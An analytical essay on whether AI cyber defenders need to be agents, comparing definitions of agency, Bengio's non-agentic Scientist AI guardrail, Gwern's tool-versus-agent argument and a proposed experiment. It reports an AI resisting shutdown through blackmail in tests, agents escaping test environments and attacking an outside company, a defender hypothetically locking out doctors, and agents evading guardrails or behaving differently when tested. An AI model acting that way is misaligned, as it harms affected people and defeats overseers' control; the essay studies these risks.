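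Defenders against such harms have to learn from near misses, simulated attacks and smaller incidents of the same kind. They can also check for danger before any harm occurs. Nouri proposes that DNA laboratories use a model to compare every order with a regularly updated database of pathogen fragments, and stop production if the model finds a toxin gene or an unusual combination. The screening would still miss a dangerous sequence if it resembled nothing in the database and the model classed it as ordinary. Fixed measures that don't depend on recognising the attack, such as stocks of protective equipment, would then have to limit the harm.

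## Must a defender be an agent to keep pace with one?

Automatic feedback adjusts a defence towards a standard that people chose in advance. A defending agent could also invent and carry out a response to an unfamiliar attack. Some writers think only such a defender can keep up with an attacking agent. Others would rather not build one, because an agent with access to everything it protects could do great harm if it went wrong. The two groups also disagree about what an agent is.

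### Two definitions of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe agency as a combination of three properties, each a matter of degree.

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A fully conscious person who cannot move or communicate has none.
- Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing.
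- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

They argue that an AI needs all three to cause the disasters they fear, so removing one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. They don't count prediction alone as a goal. A program that estimates how likely a message is to be spam has no preference about the answer, but it gets one if its designer artificially gives one category twice the weight.

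*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a causal test. A system is an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) when its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can choose to go left or right. It moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, choosing left would be better. A mouse that learned this and switched to left would pass the test. A rock blocking a pipe would fail, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

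A thermostat also fails to adapt. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

The table applies both definitions to four defenders. Only the thermostat's result on the causal test comes directly from Kenton and colleagues.

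| System | Three properties | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely agentic: one switch and almost no intelligence | Fails alone, passes with its design process |
| Spam filter that retrains | No goal if it only estimates probabilities | Fails between updates; otherwise depends on which effects count |
| Automatic software patcher | Agentic within a narrow field | Passes if it revises a patch that didn't work |
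| AI told to keep a network safe by any lawful means | Strongly agentic | Passes |

The definitions differ most on the spam filter. If a fault sent everything marked as spam to the top of the inbox, a filter that learns only to predict which messages users call spam would keep marking the same ones, regardless of the effect on anyone's email. But if its makers reversed the scoring used in training, it would learn to give the opposite answers. If the score counts as an effect, the filter and its training together pass the causal test, even though the filter has no goal in Bengio and colleagues' sense.

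Kenton and colleagues also disagree with Bengio and colleagues about systems that have stopped learning. Kenton's group would not generally call a game-playing program an agent once its training is over, because its policy can no longer change, but Bengio's group would still call it goal-directed. An AI agent built on a language model can pass the causal test even with fixed weights, because it sees the results of its actions and can change its plan.

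*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the causal test because researchers can draw essentially the same situation in two ways and find an agent in only one of them. It also calls the method theoretical rather than practical. Bengio and colleagues' three properties are vaguer but more useful for designing a defence, because an engineer can vary each one separately.

The spam filter shows that a defender can learn from attacks without having goals. But it can only sort messages, so it cannot decide to trace the spammer's servers or warn the bank being impersonated. Whether a defender must be an agent depends on how often it needs a response that nobody prepared in advance.

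### Scientist AI, a defender that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a non-agentic system. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data and gives each a probability. Its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. The system keeps no memory between questions and has no goals. Bengio founded LawZero to develop the idea, and in *Introducing LawZero* he compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

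Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail, a check on another AI's actions before they take effect. It would estimate the chance of harm from each proposed action and block the action if the chance was above a limit:

P(harm) = sum over theories of [ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true) ]

Suppose an AI agent at a waterworks proposes to install a pump update. Scientist AI assigns a 70% probability to the theory that the update is genuine, in which case the risk of harm is 0.1%, and 30% to the theory that someone has tampered with the file, in which case the risk is 40%. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 12%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the update. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would put the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

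A guardrail that predicts consequences has an advantage against an adaptive attacker over a filter that only recognises past attacks, because it could stop a method nobody had used before. It could also block an action without waiting for a person.

The full system is still a research plan. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields and have not yet shown that these methods work at larger scale. In the short term, the group would adapt an existing language model, which it concedes would be less reliable. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio still sees the approach as a possible independent layer of oversight for more powerful agents.

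A guardrail also covers only the agents whose operators install it, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home will not install one. A bank could use the same kind of predictor to assess requests to its own systems, but it would have only those requests to assess, whereas an installed guardrail checks each action its agent proposes.

Bengio and colleagues, who advocate non-agentic AI, acknowledge this gap. They want laws and treaties to limit the agents that other people build, but accept that these cannot eliminate the risk. Someone could even turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. They conclude that a safe agentic superintelligence "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system", and would use Scientist AI to study whether anyone can build one safely.

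### The case that tools lose to agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs that only answer questions will lose to AIs that act, for two reasons. Users want results rather than advice, so they will prefer an AI that does the work. Agents will also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

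Part of this argument is almost a proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful. The argument doesn't cover safety, and an agent's wider choice of actions includes harmful ones.

A defender that can choose what to examine next can investigate an intrusion with less data. Suppose an intruder has passed through six of a company's 500 computers, and each computer's records show where the intruder came from. Starting from the last computer, an agent can follow the trail by reading six sets of records. A tool that can't request more data needs all 500 sets at the start to be sure of having the right six. A person could fetch the records one set at a time as the tool identifies them, but would have to be available at every step.

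Bengio and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for science. Scientist AI would suggest the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty most, and people would carry them out. A system can identify the most useful next step without taking it, which answers much of Gwern's point about intelligence but not the one about speed.

Another worry is that tools may become agents. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a companion to a book on AI risk, claims that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. It mentions an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But developers had trained o1 to solve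 problems, so its behavior is weak evidence about a system that learns only to estimate probabilities.

A better example from Gwern is GPT-3, which learned only to predict text but could still imitate agents well. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a predictor can imitate agents, so they eventually want to train Scientist AI from scratch to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

### Could loyal agents still lose?

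Some writers doubt that agents would be enough either. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd assumes that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, and that it reliably follows orders. Several people or governments might then control such systems. Herd fears that the most ruthless would attack first while the others were still hoping for peace.

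*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) argues that the defender's difficulty is partly legal. An attacking AI can break into servers, steal money and manipulate people, while a defending AI that follows its operators' wishes has to obey the law, because its operators are liable for what it does. A private security company has few legal options outside its clients' systems. An AI police force could act only after someone had broken a law, and only within its territory, while an AI army that acted abroad could start a war.

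Operating legally also helps defenders. As otto.barten and Martin note, a lawful defender may have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. For instance, banks can openly warn each other about a fraudster, who has to hide from all of them.

The post's central claim, its "single domain theorem", is that an attacker that wins in one domain breaks the whole defence if winning there is enough to take over. This is true by definition, so the dispute is over whether any such domain exists. The post suggests that an extremely deadly bioweapon might qualify. It rates biology as strongly favouring attack and computer security as moderately favouring it, but describes these ratings as speculative.

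The claim does show why the weakest domain matters so much. Suppose there are five domains, and losing any one would be decisive. If each domain has three independent layers of protection, and each layer misses 20% of attacks, an attack on a domain succeeds 0.8% of the time (0.2³). An attacker who tries all five once has about a 4% chance of winning at least one. If one domain has only one layer instead of three, that chance rises to 23%. Making the other four domains perfectly secure would reduce it only to 20%.

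Buterin is more optimistic about defence. He favours "defensive acceleration", the faster development of technologies that protect people, such as better vaccines and more secure software. Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in ordinary institutions. Their example of early internet worms supports this view, because none of the measures that contained the worms required a defending agent.

However, the internet survived the worms, so the example is good evidence about attacks that a society can recover from, but it doesn't address claims about irreversible ones. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post, Herd accepts that measures like Buterin's would work against AGI. He thinks they would fail against an AI that could innovate and plan far better than any person, so they would provide only months to years of safety. Even that short a delay could be valuable if defenders used it well.

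### The delay of human approval

Gwern's argument about speed is based on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

Suppose a program detects an intruder and drafts a response in two minutes, and a person takes 30 minutes to approve it. Whether that delay matters depends on the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardest test network, so a response after 32 minutes would have come very early in a typical run. But if stopping the attack required 20 approvals in sequence, the approvals alone would take ten hours, longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took just over five.

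Approval can also become worthless. A reviewer who receives 400 proposals in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, and may start to accept them all. Gwern sees signs of this in American drone warfare, where workload is turning human control into a formality. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the humans at first improved the programs' choices. But by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

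Chess is a favourable case for removing people because the rules never change, everyone agrees on who won, and a mistake loses only a game. Gwern also mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system ran up heavy losses, and explains that people who have little part in a process can struggle to step in quickly. That case shows the danger of leaving people out as well as the pressure to do so.

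The delay is a strong argument for automatic action, but that doesn't require an agent. A bank card locks after three wrong PINs without anyone's approval, and a guardrail could block a dangerous command just as quickly. People can also approve a class of responses in advance, such as disconnecting any office computer for up to an hour. The delay remains only for responses nobody anticipated, where an agent would have its main advantage.

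### Rehearsal, access and computing power

A defender can prepare for more attacks by rehearsing them. Bengio and colleagues compare this to how AlphaGo learned Go. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, and AlphaGo became better than any person by practising on games generated from them. Scientist AI would similarly learn from situations generated by its world model, including dangerous ones that rarely appear in real data. Bengio and colleagues would also use it to create stress tests for other AIs.

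A tool can therefore rehearse, but only within its model of the world. The rules of Go are complete, whereas a model of a company's network might leave out a supplier who still has a working password. An attacker who found that supplier could attack in a way the defender had never practised against.

Defenders can also practise against a real AI attacker on a copy of their network. The attacker would be an agent by both definitions, but the system guarding the live network would not have to be. This keeps agents out of the live defence, provided the test environment contains them. AISI's test environment failed to do so in July 2026.

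A defender can rehearse attacks more easily than an outside attacker because it has access to its own systems. It can read its source code, copy its network and place sensors anywhere, while the attacker usually has to explore. The defender may also have more to spend. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, a company with $100,000 could attack a copy of its network about 595 times. A criminal with a tenth of that budget could attack the real network about 60 times, risking detection each time.

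These advantages don't depend on the defender being an agent, and they could make up for some of a tool's lack of flexibility. They are much smaller for a rural hospital with no security team and no full list of its equipment. An attacker also gets more out of its computing budget when it can choose among thousands of such hospitals, each paying for its own defence.

### When the defending agent goes wrong

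An agent that guards a network needs broad access to it, so its mistakes could be as damaging as an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways an agent can end up with the wrong goal. Its designers may specify the goal badly, or the agent may learn a goal that matches theirs in training but not in use. An agent told to prevent intrusions might lock out doctors whose logins look unusual. It might also resist being switched off, since a network without its defender is easier to attack.

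There is some evidence for this second danger. Fortune describes a test by Anthropic in which its Claude model, in some scenarios, tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were artificial, so they don't show how often a working defender would do anything similar. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents is closer to ordinary use, because nobody had designed that test to provoke an attack on an outside company.

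A defending agent must be reliable enough to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 organisations suffer a serious intrusion each year, and that defending agents would cut this to 10. If each organisation's agent had a 0.5% chance a year of causing equally serious harm, the agents would cause five incidents a year on average, and the total would be 15, still better than 20. At 1%, the benefit would disappear. If all the organisations used the same model, its failures might happen together, which could be much worse than the same number spread over many years.

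Designers can reduce the risk by limiting what the agent can do. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents, with limited knowledge and few possible actions, might be safe enough to use. The automatic patchers in DARPA's contest are close to narrow agents of this kind, as long as they can only propose code changes and not install them.

A more capable defending agent could have its actions checked by a non-agentic guardrail. The agent could then respond to new attacks in ways nobody had planned, and the guardrail could reject dangerous responses faster than a person could. But Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI may find a way round it. If checking an action took as much computing as choosing it, the defender would need twice as much computing per action as the attacker. They add that more research is needed on whether a guardrail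 could guarantee safety with a powerful agent that hides its goals.

### An experiment to decide between them

Tools and agents have not yet faced the same adaptive attacker under equal conditions in any of the tests described so far. Researchers could arrange this on a cyber range by giving identical networks to five kinds of defender:

- fixed protection with automatic responses written in advance;
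- a non-agentic predictor that blocks dangerous requests;
- an adviser that proposes responses for a person to approve;
- an agent that chooses and carries out its own responses;
- the same agent, with the predictor able to block its actions.

The AI defenders should use the same underlying model, and all five defenders should have the same access, budget and time to rehearse. Each would face ten successive attacks by an AI that kept notes on its own failures. From the sixth attack on, the researchers would give the attacker methods that no defender had practised against. They would record successful intrusions, interruptions to legitimate users and any unauthorised action by the defender.

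The human adviser should work under two conditions, one in which the attack continues while the person decides and one in which the researchers pause the attacker until the decision is made. If the adviser matched the agent only when the attacker was paused, human delay would explain the agent's advantage. If the agent still did better with the attacker paused, it would have some advantage besides speed, such as better judgement or a better choice of what to investigate. If the predictor kept up with the agent and the adviser after the sixth attack, Gwern's claim would look doubtful for this kind of defence.

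Researchers would need about 290 series per defender to reliably distinguish one that survives 80% of its series from one that survives 70%. At $168 an attack, the attacks alone would cost roughly $490,000 per defender, which a government or a large AI company could afford.

The same experiment would be much less informative about whether the agent is safe. An agent that misbehaved in 1% of its series would have about a 5% chance of completing all 290 without an incident, and one that misbehaved in 0.1% would have a 75% chance. An agent might also behave better in a test than in use if it could tell them apart.
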